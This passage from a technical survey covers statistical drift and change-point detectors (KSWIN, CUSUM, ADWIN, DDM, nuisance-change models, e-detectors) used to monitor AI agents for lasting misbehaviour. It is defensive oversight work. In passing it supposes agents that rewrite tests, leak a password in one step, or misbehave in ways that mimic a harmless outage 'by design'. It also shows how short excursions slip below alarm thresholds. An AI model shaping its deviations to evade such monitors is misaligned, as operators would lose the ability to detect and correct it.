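The detectors so far look for a change in an average. KSWIN compares whole distributions, so it can also notice when scores become more erratic. Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020), in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*, keep a sliding window of fixed length, take its newest $r$ values, and draw another $r$ at random from the rest. KSWIN then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and declares drift if

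$$\sup_x |F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{recent}}(x)| > \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \alpha}{r}}.$$

Raab and colleagues use $r = 30$ and, because KSWIN runs so many tests, reduce $\alpha$ to 0.0001, so the gap must exceed 0.55. In the running example, the distributions before and after the departure differ by at most 0.38, so whether KSWIN raised an alarm would depend on chance variation in the two samples. Raising $r$ to 63 would lower the threshold to about 0.38. KSWIN also has limited time to detect the change, because once the window has moved past the change point, both samples come from the departure.

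Raab and colleagues designed KSWIN to monitor inputs without labels. They assume that the inputs always change when the right answers do, but Cerqueira and colleagues' test with changed labels shows how that assumption can fail. Others apply KSWIN to errors. For scores of 0 and 1, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the difference between the two error rates, so KSWIN compares two averages, with a high threshold.

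Raab and colleagues accept that some false alarms will remain, but argue that these are harmless because they only cause the model to retrain on recent data. That argument would not apply to a monitor that halts agents.

### How each responds to an excursion

The table compares the detectors on an agent whose failure rate has been a steady 10% over 1,000 episodes. In the first column of results, the agent then fails every episode, and in the second, its failure rate rises to 30% and stays there. The figures come from the formulas and assume exact error rates, with no chance variation. Page–Hinkley uses the common settings $k = 0.005$ and $h = 50$, HDDM_A is one-sided, and the others use the settings given above. The CUSUM is designed to detect a rise from 10% to 30%, with a guaranteed ARL of 938.

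| Detector | Failures in a row until alarm | Episodes at 30% until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| HDDM_A | 5 | 95 |
| CUSUM | 7 | 45 |
| ADWIN | 10 | 226 |
| KSWIN | 19 | Only by chance |
| DDM | 21 | 104 |
| Page–Hinkley | 58 | 294 |

The comparison shows how long an excursion can last without triggering each detector, but it does not rank them, because their false-alarm rates differ and CUSUM has the advantage of being given both failure rates. After this history, a burst of fewer than eight episodes cannot trigger ADWIN, however bad the episodes are, because $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$ would exceed 1 and averages of scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by that much. ADWIN therefore has a built-in minimum duration, but it takes a long time to detect moderate departures.

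Of these detectors, only DDM has an original rule that explicitly allows for a problem that goes away. In this example, it reaches the warning level after 11 failures in a row and the drift level after 21, so an excursion of 11 to 20 failures counts as a false alarm if the agent then recovers. The error rate takes about 46 ordinary episodes to fall back below the warning level after 11 failures, and nearly 300 after 15. A second excursion during the longer recovery could push the error rate over the drift level.

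Wang and colleagues handle the shortest excursions separately. Their method predicts each value in a stream and examines the errors. If an error is unusually large, the method waits for the next one. If that is normal, it treats the first as an outlier and doesn't pass it to the drift detector. They argue that some waiting is unavoidable, since a single extreme value could be either an outlier or the start of a drift. However, waiting for one observation identifies only excursions that last one step. The running example's four-step excursion would reach the drift detector, just as a departure would.

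### What the benchmarks found

In November 2026, Iovine and colleagues published a comparison of ten detectors, which did not include KSWIN. They ran the detectors with default settings on 16 datasets, using the errors of a simple classifier that predicts the most common class among recent, similar observations. ADWIN found the largest share of the drifts and was among the fastest, along with CUSUM, HDDM and a window-based method called SEED, but ADWIN and SEED produced more false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM were more precise but slower. Abrupt drifts were generally easier to detect than gradual ones, and no detector was best on every measure.

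They also tested three detectors on one dataset with gradual drifts while varying the classifier that supplied the errors. The score in the next table is the time between false alarms divided by the detection delay, multiplied by the share of drifts detected, so higher is better.

| Classifier supplying the errors | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
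| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

On the same data, DDM ranked first with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and last with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. Its average time between false alarms fell from about 238,000 observations with naive Bayes to 1,400 with the Hoeffding tree. Even the first-place score is doubtful, since DDM missed 70% of the drifts with naive Bayes and ranked first only because it so rarely raised a false alarm.

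Cerqueira and colleagues concluded that the choice of classifier matters less. They tuned 14 detectors on real datasets with artificial drifts, then repeated one test with five classifiers, and report that the detectors' ranking stayed largely the same. The best detectors did keep their places, but Page–Hinkley scored 0.78 with one classifier and at most 0.06 with the other four. In the main test, which used Hoeffding trees, Page–Hinkley was among the worst detectors even after tuning. The window-based methods SEED and STEPD did best overall, but their average F1 scores for abruptly changed labels were only 0.37 and 0.33. GMA found nearly every drift, but at least nine in ten of its alarms were false.

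Comparing detectors at their default settings partly measures how cautious those settings are. To avoid this, Oda (September 2026) first adjusted each detector on streams without drift to eliminate false alarms, then tested it on new streams. DDM and EDDM gave false alarms at every setting Oda tried. Page–Hinkley stopped giving them only at a threshold so high that it missed every drift in one of the two streams with real drift. ADWIN missed 60% of the drifts in that stream. All the adjusted detectors that monitor errors still raised alarms when the inputs changed but the right answers did not.

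DDM looks precise in Iovine and colleagues' benchmark but very poor in Oda's. The different classifiers probably explain much of this, since DDM's false alarms varied widely between naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree. Early luck may also have contributed. Gama and colleagues reported no false alarms on a stable set of census data, but that result comes from one dataset and one kind of model.

Oda also proposes a rival method, which compares older and newer data and reports whether the inputs or the right answers have changed. It had no false alarms and no misses in the same tests, though each type of stream had only ten repetitions and the method took 500 to 1,650 observations to respond. A benchmark tends to favour a method designed by the same person, so the results for the established detectors are more informative than the perfect score. Adjusting a detector to give no false alarms on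 some streams did not always prevent them on others. At every threshold tried, Oda's reimplementation of a method called WATCH gave false alarms on two of five new streams without drift.

In an earlier study, *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems*, Omar, Bogner and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about KSWIN. They compared the accuracy and energy use of seven detectors. For abrupt drifts, 93% of KSWIN's alarms were correct, compared with 60% for HDDM_W and 51% for ADWIN. They called HDDM_A, Page–Hinkley, DDM and EDDM unusable because fewer than one in ten tests of these detectors ended in a correct alarm. KSWIN used about three times as much energy as Page–Hinkley.

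The study's design explains much of the disagreement. Omar and colleagues trained each classifier once, on the first 8,500 observations, whereas the classifiers in the 2026 studies kept learning. The data were synthetic, and each drift reversed the right answers, so an accurate classifier suddenly became wrong almost every time. This produced the large gap that KSWIN needs. Each test also stopped at the first alarm, so a detector that gave one false alarm in the 1,500 observations before the first abrupt drift failed, even if it would have found the drift promptly afterwards.

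KSWIN did much worse in one of Khan and Sadaoui's tests, which measured how well a classifier performed when it retrained after every alarm. On real network traffic, a naive Bayes classifier scored 0.38 with KSWIN and 0.80 with each of the other five window-based detectors, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. This suggests that frequent retraining on small samples can do harm, but it does not show how accurate KSWIN's alarms were.

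### Using drift detectors on agents

These benchmarks assume that labels arrive immediately. Labels for agents usually arrive late, if at all. No one may know whether an agent's report was accurate until somebody checks it, and the steps within an episode often have no right answer to compare them with. Oda found that real drift was detected 1,300 observations after the change when labels arrived without delay, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 observations late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late.

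Missing labels delay detection even more. Suppose an operator's agents complete 200 episodes a day, of which people check ten. In the example where the failure rate rises from 10% to 30%, ADWIN needs 226 labelled episodes. Collecting them would take just over a day if people checked every episode, but takes more than three weeks at ten a day. CUSUM needs only 45, which takes four and a half days, so when labels are scarce it helps a lot to know the baseline failure rate and the size of rise to look for, both of which CUSUM uses.

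A judge can score every episode immediately, which removes the wait for labels, but the detector's results then depend on the judge as well as the agent. In the benchmarks, changing only the classifier moved DDM from first place to last. An operator should therefore test a detector on healthy scores from the same judge and agent that it will monitor, and not rely on a published ranking. Monitoring the inputs instead, such as the kinds of task that arrive, requires no labels and can help explain an alarm, but it will not detect a change in how the agent handles the same tasks.

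HDDM and ADWIN have an advantage when the distribution of the scores is unknown, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The inequality still requires independent scores, so it suits separate episodes better than neighbouring steps.

After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older scores and DDM starts again from the data since the warning. This is sensible when the world has changed and the model must be updated. A monitor for agents should instead keep the healthy scores, because it needs a fixed baseline, as the Bayesian alarm rule does.

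DDM's two levels may be more useful for agents than its formula. At the warning level, an operator could increase the number of episodes people check each day from ten to 50. That would supply labels five times as fast when they are most needed, and would add little work if the agent recovered.

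## Telling a temporary excursion from a lasting departure

All the detectors described so far can mistake an excursion for a departure if the excursion lasts long enough. Their settings can be changed to tolerate longer excursions, but this usually delays the detection of real departures. Some of this delay comes from the detectors' design, but some is unavoidable.

### What no rule can do

Suppose an excursion lasts $L$ steps, and the first $L$ scores of a departure have the same distribution as the scores of the excursion. An alarm rule can use only the scores so far, so whether it raises an alarm during those $L$ steps depends only on scores that have the same distribution in both cases. If the scores leave the baseline at step $\nu$ and the alarm comes at time $T$, then

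$$P_{\text{departure}}(\nu \le T < \nu + L) = P_{\text{excursion}}(\nu \le T < \nu + L).$$

If the rule raises an alarm during at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of such excursions, the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$, and so is the left. The rule therefore misses at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of departures during their first $L$ steps. If an operator wants to interrupt no more than 5% of ten-step excursions, at least 95% of departures will go undetected for their first ten steps, so the mean delay is at least 9.5 steps.

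The proof makes no assumption about how the rule works, so it applies to both CUSUM and a large neural network that reads the same scores. A rule can tell the two cases apart only if it uses something that differs between them.

A slight difference in scores does little to distinguish excursions from departures. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and vary around 1.5 in a four-step excursion but around 1 in a departure. The best test that raises an alarm on 5% of excursions catches only 26% of departures by the fourth step. Because departures have the lower mean, it raises an alarm when the four scores average less than 0.68. But four healthy scores also average less than that 91% of the time, so the test would be useless as a monitor.

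An operator can still estimate which case is more likely. In the phone-app experiments of Zhang and colleagues, agents returned from most of their deviations, usually quickly. Suppose that 70% of deviations are excursions, and that an agent on an excursion has an even chance of returning at each step. A new deviation then has a 30% probability of being a departure. This rises to 63% if the agent has not returned after two steps, and to 87% after four. If excursions lasted ten steps on average, the probability after four steps would be only 40%, so knowing how long excursions usually last is as important as choosing a good detector.

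### The price of patience

With an allowance of $k = 0.5$, each score of 1.5 adds 1 to the CUSUM total, so the threshold $h$ has to be above 10 to ignore ten such scores in a row. By Siegmund's formula, raising $h$ from 5 to just above 10 increases the mean delay in detecting a shift of 1 from about 10 steps to about 20.

Raising the threshold $h$ also makes false alarms much rarer. An approximation in Noonan (2021), *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, simplifies in this case to an ARL of about $6.4\,e^h$ steps, so raising $h$ from 5 to 10 increases the ARL from about 950 steps to about 141,000. Few operators would need so high an ARL for its own sake, but here the threshold depends on the length of the excursions rather than on chance variation at the baseline.

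A threshold just above 10 is enough to prevent an alarm only if the total starts at zero and no high scores follow the excursion. With ordinary variation before and after it, about seven in ten of these excursions would cause an alarm. Reducing that to one in twenty requires a threshold of about 13.7, which raises the mean delay to about 28 steps.

Ignoring more intense excursions requires a higher threshold, which delays the detection of lasting changes. To ignore $L$ scores of height $a$, the threshold must satisfy $h > L(a - \tfrac{1}{2})$, and the delay in detecting a lasting shift of 1 is about $2h$. Ignoring ten scores of 3 would therefore require a threshold above 25 and a delay of about 50 steps.

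A simpler approach is to require the deviation to persist. *Change Point--Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026) describes a monitor for signals from an optical pulse sensor that confirms a change only after $K$ consecutive deviating frames and restarts the count after a single normal one. Both this rule and the alternative, raising the threshold, risk missing subtle shifts. If a monitor for the running example raises an alarm after 11 consecutive scores above 0, its mean delay is 36 steps, because about one score in six during a departure is below 0 and resets the count. The rule still stops three-quarters of the ten-step excursions, because a healthy score next to the excursion has an even chance of extending the sequence to 11. CUSUM with a threshold just above 10 stops about as many excursions with little more than half the delay, because one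 low score reduces its total without erasing it.

### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Statisticians have written a lot about temporary changes, but most of that work aims to detect them rather than ignore them. Three different problems have similar names.

| Problem | What the scores do | When an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a short change | Leave the baseline, then return | Before the change ends, or within a fixed time |
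| Detecting a change that arrives in phases | Pass through temporary levels, then settle at a new one | During any phase |
| Ignoring a harmless change | Move for a harmless reason, a harmful one or both | Only after the harmful change |

Detecting a short change is called *transient* or *intermittent* change detection. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2023) describes cases where a late alarm is still useful, such as air pollution, and cases where it is worthless, such as an attack that has already hit its target. When a late alarm is worthless, it makes more sense to maximise the probability of detection within a fixed time than to minimise the average delay.

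*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) derives the best rule for the case where an alarm counts as a success only if it comes within the first $\xi$ scores after a change. If $\xi = 1$, the best rule is the Shewhart chart's limit on single scores. For longer windows, the rule adds up the evidence for every possible change point among the last $\xi$ scores and compares the total with a limit that depends on the recent scores. What happens after the window is "immaterial" to success, so the rule treats lasting and temporary changes alike.

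The ARL is a poor guide to false alarms over short periods. Sokolov and colleagues describe a rule that waits for a long fixed time and then almost certainly raises an alarm soon, whatever the scores are. The wait alone gives it a high ARL. The paper recommends limiting the probability of a false alarm in any $m$ consecutive steps, given that none has occurred before. A rule that keeps this probability below 5% for every ten consecutive steps has an ARL of at least 191, but a rule with an ARL of 191 may exceed 5%.

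Measured detection delays can be misleading when changes are short. *Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series* (2026) compares two detectors on air-pollution data in which wildfires cause bursts of fine particles. A detector that misses one burst and catches the next appears to have detected the first one late. The same could happen with an agent monitor that misses one excursion and raises an alarm during another.

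Some tools for detecting short changes can keep a temporary excursion and discard a lasting departure, which is the opposite of what a monitor for departures needs. *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) describes a change-detection package with a setting that keeps only changes above a chosen average intensity. This removes slow background drift while keeping brief, strong anomalies. With the setting at 1.2, the detector would tend to keep the running example's excursion, whose scores are 1.5, and discard the departure, whose scores average 1.

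The second problem concerns lasting changes that begin with temporary phases. When a power line fails, for example, the network passes through several phases before it settles into a new state. Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, study detectors for such changes when the length of each phase is unknown. One of them keeps a separate total for each phase $i$:

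$$\Omega^{(i)}_t = \max\big(0,\ \Omega^{(1)}_{t-1}, \dots, \Omega^{(i)}_{t-1}\big) + \ell_i(x_t),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood ratio of phase $i$ to the baseline. Each total can continue from its own last value or from that of an earlier phase, so the detector does not need to know when one phase gives way to the next. It raises an alarm when the largest total passes the threshold.

This detector would suit an agent that searches erratically for a few steps before settling into rewriting tests. But it counts the early phase as part of the change, so it is no better than CUSUM at ignoring excursions. If it is set up for an early phase with a mean of 1.5 followed by a lasting shift to a mean of 1, the excursion in the running example raises its total to a maximum of 4.5, compared with 4 for CUSUM.

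Only the third problem involves ignoring a change. For that problem, each method below depends on the excursion differing from a lasting departure in some way besides its length.

### Limiting the influence of single scores

Some excursions consist of a few extreme scores, for example when a judge misreads several replies. A monitor can limit how much each score counts. If CUSUM treats every score above 2 as exactly 2, no step can add more than 1.5 to the total, so even the most extreme scores take four steps to raise it from zero to 5. The mean delay in detecting a shift of 1 rises from about 10 steps to about 12. To ignore ten consecutive scores of any height, the threshold must be above 15, which raises the delay to about 36 steps. Without the cap, a threshold high enough to ignore ten scores of 3 gives a delay of about 50 steps.

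Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, develop this idea for data with several change points. Their method divides the data into segments, each with its own level $\theta$, and chooses the division with the lowest total cost. Every segment adds a fixed penalty $\beta$, and every observation $y$ adds a loss of

$$\min\big((y-\theta)^2,\ K^2\big).$$

Some kind of cap on the loss is provably necessary. With squared loss, or any other loss that grows without limit, a single observation that is extreme enough will always get a segment of its own. With the cap, every segment must contain more than $\beta/K^2$ observations, because absorbing a shorter segment into its neighbour would save the penalty $\beta$ and add less than that to the losses.

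The cap therefore lets an operator choose how long a deviation must last before the method can detect it. If $K$ is 2 standard deviations and $\beta$ is 40, the method ignores any deviation of ten steps or fewer, however extreme. But the method is also slow to detect the running example's departure. It needs roughly 60 steps, because a shift of 1 reduces the capped loss by only about 0.67 per score.

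Fearnhead and Rigaill's method also checks whether a single new level fits all the recent scores. Four consecutive scores of 4, 12, 8 and 20 are far from the baseline but also far from one another. With $K = 2$, a new segment could fit only one of them and would save at most 4 units of loss. The method is therefore much less likely to mistake erratic excursions for steady departures, but it can still fail when extreme scores stay close to one value for longer than the minimum duration.

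They tested the method on measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole. The probe malfunctioned for short periods and recorded very low values, which most earlier analyses had removed by hand. They also report that the method reliably distinguished tampering with wireless security devices from brief disturbances in the surroundings. Both tasks resemble the agent problem, but capping does not help with the running example's excursion, because a score of 1.5 is below the cap. The robust Bayesian detector described earlier has the same limitation.

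Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, derive limits that apply to every detector when some scores are corrupt. In their model, each score has a probability of up to $\varepsilon$ of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of the true one. How quickly a detector can respond depends on the size of the shift:

- If the shift is too small compared with the contamination, no rule can detect it reliably, because the corrupt scores can hide it completely. When 5% of scores may be corrupt and nothing is known about the others except their variance, this applies to shifts below about 0.16 standard deviations.
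- For moderate shifts, the delay falls with the square of the shift, as it does for clean data.
- For larger shifts, the delay falls more slowly if the healthy scores have heavy tails, because extreme values are then less unusual.
- For very large shifts, the delay stops falling.

The last limit exists because any single score could be corrupt, however extreme it is. If 5% of scores are corrupt, two in a row occur by chance once in 400 pairs and three in a row once in 8,000 triples. A detector therefore needs several scores to rule out corruption. Tang and colleagues prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, the mean delay in the worst case is at least

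$$\frac{3}{16}\,\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the formula gives a delay of only 0.3 steps, so it is more useful for showing how the delay depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ than for estimating its exact value.

Their detector compares the oldest scores with the newest ones, using medians for small samples and a robust average for larger ones. It comes close to these limits, but the operator has to supply the contamination level. The model also assumes that each score is corrupted independently. At 5% contamination, four particular scores in a row would all be corrupt only once in 160,000 cases, so an agent's excursions, which last several steps, do not fit the model.

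### Comparing the scores with a run of bad luck

*Separating an Outlier from a Change* (Sargun and Koksal, 2019) addresses a different question from this section, because it uses "outlier" to mean a stretch of scores that looks unusual by chance although nothing has changed. Its *information projection test* relies on Sanov's theorem from probability theory. When a long series of healthy scores happens to have an unusually high average, it almost always looks like a sample from one particular distribution $f^*$. Among all distributions with an average at least that high, $f^*$ has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline. Real changes can take any form, so scores that are far from $f^*$ are probably not due to chance.

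The test works as follows:

1. Choose a window length, a limit on the average and a limit on the divergence.
2. Calculate $f^*$ for the chosen limit on the average.
3. After each score, calculate the average over the window. If it is below its limit, continue.
4. Otherwise, calculate the divergence of the window's scores from $f^*$. Raise an alarm only if this reaches its own limit.

Suppose healthy scores are equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the limit on a window's average is 0.25. If the average reaches that limit by chance, the window will typically contain about 22% −1s, 32% 0s and 47% 1s. A window with 75% 0s and 25% 1s also averages 0.25, but the absence of −1s suggests that something has changed.

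The test would be a poor choice for the running example. Of all distributions with a mean of 1, the closest to the normal baseline is the baseline shifted up by 1, which is the departure itself, so the comparison would tend to dismiss the change that the monitor is supposed to find. Sargun and Koksal's version for continuous monitoring can skip the comparison when the average rises quickly, so it would still flag some departures.

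In simulations with three possible scores, the area under the curve of missed changes against false alarms, where smaller is better, was 0.343 for a simple moving average, 0.224 for the proposed test and 0.184 for the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. The proposed test was 25 to 670 times faster than the GLR. In another simulation, with few scores per window and eleven possible values, the GLR fitted the noise and did worse than both other methods.

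They also applied the test to monthly returns of American oil companies since 1926. The average fell below its limit seven times, and the test classified two of these falls as real changes. It classified the fall associated with the 1973 oil embargo as chance, which they cite as evidence that the test needs tuning.

The embargo also shows why the test does not solve the agent problem. An embargo has a real external cause, as does an excursion that starts when a package server fails. The test checks whether the healthy process could have produced the scores, but an operator needs to know whether a real disturbance is harmless. That requires comparing the scores with those seen during harmless disturbances.

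### Modelling the harmless change

Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, make that comparison directly. Their example is an electric motor whose vibrations change when a bearing fails, but also when the load on the motor changes. The operator wants to detect the failure, which they call the *critical* change, and ignore the load, which they call the *nuisance* change. Their model uses four distributions:

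- $f$, when neither change has happened;
- $f_n$, after only the harmless change;
- $g$, after only the harmful change;
- $g_n$, after both.

For each possible starting step $k$, the detector compares the best harmful explanation of the scores with the best harmless one. Let $Q_p(a,b)$ be the sum of $\log p(x_i)$ over steps $a$ to $b$, which measures how well a distribution $p$ explains those scores. The detector calculates

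$$\log \Lambda(k,t) = \max\big(Q_g(k,t),\ Q_{g_n}(k,t)\big) - \max_{j}\big(Q_f(k,j-1) + Q_{f_n}(j,t)\big).$$

The second maximum covers every step $j$ from $k$ onwards at which the harmless change could have begun, plus $j = t+1$, which means it has not happened yet. The detector raises an alarm when $\log \Lambda(k,t)$ reaches a threshold $b$ for some $k$ in a recent window. High scores therefore trigger an alarm only if they are also hard to explain as harmless.

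Lau and Tay prove that the ARL is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^b$, whenever the harmless change happens. The worst-case delay is at most about $b/I$ when $b$ is large, where

$$I = \min_{p \in \{g,\,g_n\}}\ \min_{q \in \{f,\,f_n\}} D(p\|q),$$

the smallest divergence of a harmful state from a harmless one.

The delay therefore grows as the harmful and harmless states become more alike. If $g$ and $f_n$ are identical, $I$ is zero and the delay is unbounded, which agrees with the impossibility proof.

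For the coding agents, suppose the harmless change is a server outage, which raises the straying score by 1.5, and the harmful change is a departure, which raises it by 1. If both happen, the score rises by 2.5. The monitor can also use a second score that counts failed commands. An outage raises this second score by 3 standard deviations, and a departure doesn't affect it. The two scores vary independently. The next table compares a monitor that uses only the straying score with one that uses both, at a guaranteed ARL of 938.

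| | Straying score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| $D(g\|f)$, departure against baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $D(g\|f_n)$, departure against outage | 0.125 | 4.6 |
| $D(g_n\|f)$, both against baseline | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| $D(g_n\|f_n)$, both against outage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Approximate limit on the delay, in steps | 60 | 15 |

With only the straying score, the monitor has to distinguish a mean of 1 from a mean of 1.5, which takes about 60 steps. Adding the count of failed commands reduces this to 15, close to the 14 steps that CUSUM would need with the same guarantee if there were no outages to ignore. The count was a poor score on its own, but here it helps to identify the harmless change.

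Lau and Tay show that a simpler, two-stage approach does worse because any mistake in the first stage carries over to the second. In the first stage, the monitor runs separate CUSUMs for the harmless and harmful changes. Once it detects a harmless change, it looks only for a move from $f_n$ to $g_n$. With only the straying score, the monitor can mistake a departure for an outage in the first stage. In the second, it then compares a mean of 2.5, if something is wrong, with a mean of 1.5, if nothing is. The departure's mean of 1 is closer to 1.5, so it counts as evidence that nothing is wrong, and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

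In Lau and Tay's simulations, their detector had shorter delays than the two-stage rule and a moving average when false alarms were rare. But on real bearing data, it was only 1 to 4 samples faster. Faulty and healthy bearings vibrated so differently that every method detected the fault quickly, and Lau and Tay suggest that a simpler rule may be good enough in such cases.

The detector needs a modification to handle excursions, because Lau and Tay assume that a harmless change is permanent and their model does not include a return to the baseline. In the coding example, the detector does not respond to an average outage while it continues, but if the outage lasts ten steps, $\log \Lambda$ climbs to 5 after the agent has recovered. After an outage of more than about 15 steps, it would cross the threshold of 7.5. Allowing the harmless explanation to switch back from $f_n$ to $f$ fixes this.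 The guarantee on false alarms still holds because the second maximum then covers the true explanation.

The greater difficulty is knowing the distributions. An operator can collect examples of outages, but an unfamiliar kind of excursion may look more like a departure than like any known harmless change. The reverse error is more serious, because an agent whose misbehaviour resembles an outage, by accident or by design, will appear harmless for as long as the resemblance lasts.

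### When an excursion should not be ignored

Some excursions do harm before they end. An agent can send a password to a stranger in one step and then return to its task. Sokolov and colleagues' case of the late alarm applies to this kind of harm, because an alarm that waits to see whether the behaviour lasts is as bad as no alarm. Choosing how long to wait therefore requires weighing the consequences as well as the statistics.

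Suppose that halting an agent that would have recovered costs $C$, and that each further step of deviation does harm worth $c$. Let $p$ be the current probability that the deviation is a departure, and $r$ the probability that an excursion ends at the next step. Waiting one more step is worthwhile if

$$r\,(1-p)\,C > c.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent recovers at the next step, multiplied by the loss that its recovery would avoid. In the earlier example, where 70% of deviations are excursions and each excursion has an even chance of ending at every step, this probability, $r(1-p)$, is 0.35 at the start, 0.11 after three steps and 0.06 after four. If a step of deviation does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken halt, the operator should wait four steps. If it does half as much harm, the operator should halt the agent immediately, even though it would probably have recovered.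 A milder response, such as temporarily removing the agent's permission to delete files, would reduce $c$ and allow a longer wait.

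## Setting the alarm threshold when healthy behaviour is known only from samples

Most of the thresholds so far assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly, but in practice the operator must estimate it from a sample of healthy scores. With 30 independent scores from the running example, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.18. An estimate that is 0.18 too low makes every healthy score look slightly worse than it is. By Siegmund's formula, the ARL of a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ then falls from 938 steps to about 220. An estimate that is 0.18 too high raises the ARL to about 4,800 but lengthens the delay from 10 steps to 15. The operator doesn't know how far off the estimate is, or in which direction, and so doesn't know the detector's actual ARL or delay.

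### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Running a standard significance test after every step, and raising an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level, causes too many false alarms because the 5% applies to a single test. If each step has its own test and the scores are independent, a healthy agent gets through $n$ steps without an alarm with probability $0.95^n$. About 40% of healthy agents would trigger an alarm within 10 steps and 92% within 50, and the ARL is only 20 steps.

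Testing all the scores so far at the 5% level at every step raises the probability of a false alarm more slowly at first than independent tests would, because successive tests share most of their data. The probability still reaches about a third by step 50 and tends to 100% as the stream continues. A rolling z-test on judge scores has the same flaw. The operator could divide the 5% among the steps, testing each of 50 steps at 0.1%, but would have to know the number of steps in advance.

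### Bets against "no change"

An *e-value* is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It can be read as the payout on a bet of one unit of money against "no change". While the agent is healthy, no strategy makes a profit on average from such bets, so a large profit is evidence of a change. The likelihood ratio of a single score is an e-value, since its mean at the baseline is exactly 1. But there are others that need much less knowledge of the baseline. For scores between 0 and 1 whose healthy mean is at most $\mu_0$, one can use

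$$e_t = 1 + \lambda\,(x_t - \mu_0), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1/\mu_0.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet, and the bettor must choose it before seeing $x_t$. Healthy scores can have any distribution, and it can vary from step to step, as long as the mean of each score, given everything that came before, is at most $\mu_0$.

Suppose a healthy agent breaks a rule in at most 10% of episodes, and $\lambda = 2$. A violation multiplies the bettor's money by 2.8 and a clean episode multiplies it by 0.8. At a 10% violation rate, the average multiplier is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the bet is fair.

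A bettor who reinvests everything has a fortune equal to the product of the e-values. This fortune is an *e-process*, a quantity whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops watching, even if the decision to stop depends on the data. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the fortune ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

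A single e-process falls while the agent behaves well, like a CUSUM without its floor at zero. At a violation rate of 10%, its logarithm falls by about 0.1 per episode. If the rate rises to 30% after 200 healthy episodes, the e-process takes about 148 more episodes to reach a value of 20, because it first has to recover from this decline. An e-process started at the change would take about 20 episodes.

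### From bets to an e-detector

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every step. Each step adds one new unit of money to the total, which then rides on the next bet:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,e_t, \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with an e-value in place of the likelihood ratio. By step $t$ the bettor has put in $t$ units. Since the bets are fair at best, the expected total at any stopping time $\tau$ is no more than the expected amount put in:

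$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau].$$

Shin and colleagues define an *e-detector* as any non-negative process with this property. The guarantee on the ARL then follows as it did for Shiryaev–Roberts. At the alarm time $T$, the total $M_T$ is at least the threshold $A$, so $A \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[M_T] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$. A threshold of 1,000 gives an ARL of at least 1,000, without simulation or a model of the healthy scores.

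In the example with $\lambda = 2$, a long series of clean episodes brings $M$ to 4, where the unit added at each step offsets the loss. The next eight episodes go as follows, with $A = 1{,}000$.

| Episode | Result | $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violation | $5 \times 2.8 = 14$ |
| 2 | Clean | $15 \times 0.8 = 12$ |
| 3 | Violation | 36 |
| 4 | Violation | 105 |
| 5 | Clean | 85 |
| 6 | Violation | 240 |
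| 7 | Violation | 674 |
| 8 | Violation | 1,889 (alarm) |

An excursion of four violations in a row would raise $M$ from 4 to 340, and each clean episode after that would lower it by about a fifth. If the violation rate rose to 30% and stayed there, $\log M$ would grow by about 0.15 per episode. The leading term of the delay would then be 45 episodes, almost exactly the same as for a CUSUM when the operator knows both rates. The advantage of an e-detector over CUSUM is that its threshold remains valid when the operator knows only an upper limit on the healthy mean, though it is no better at ignoring excursions.

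Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose points difference varied too irregularly to fit any obvious model. They assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points and that the average in the team's poor period was at most −1. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the detector found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

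The best $\lambda$ depends on the size of the change, which the operator rarely knows. But an average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the operator can average over several values of $\lambda$ instead of choosing one. With three values, the average is at least a third of the best e-detector, so averaging loses at most $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ units of evidence, or about seven episodes' worth in the example.

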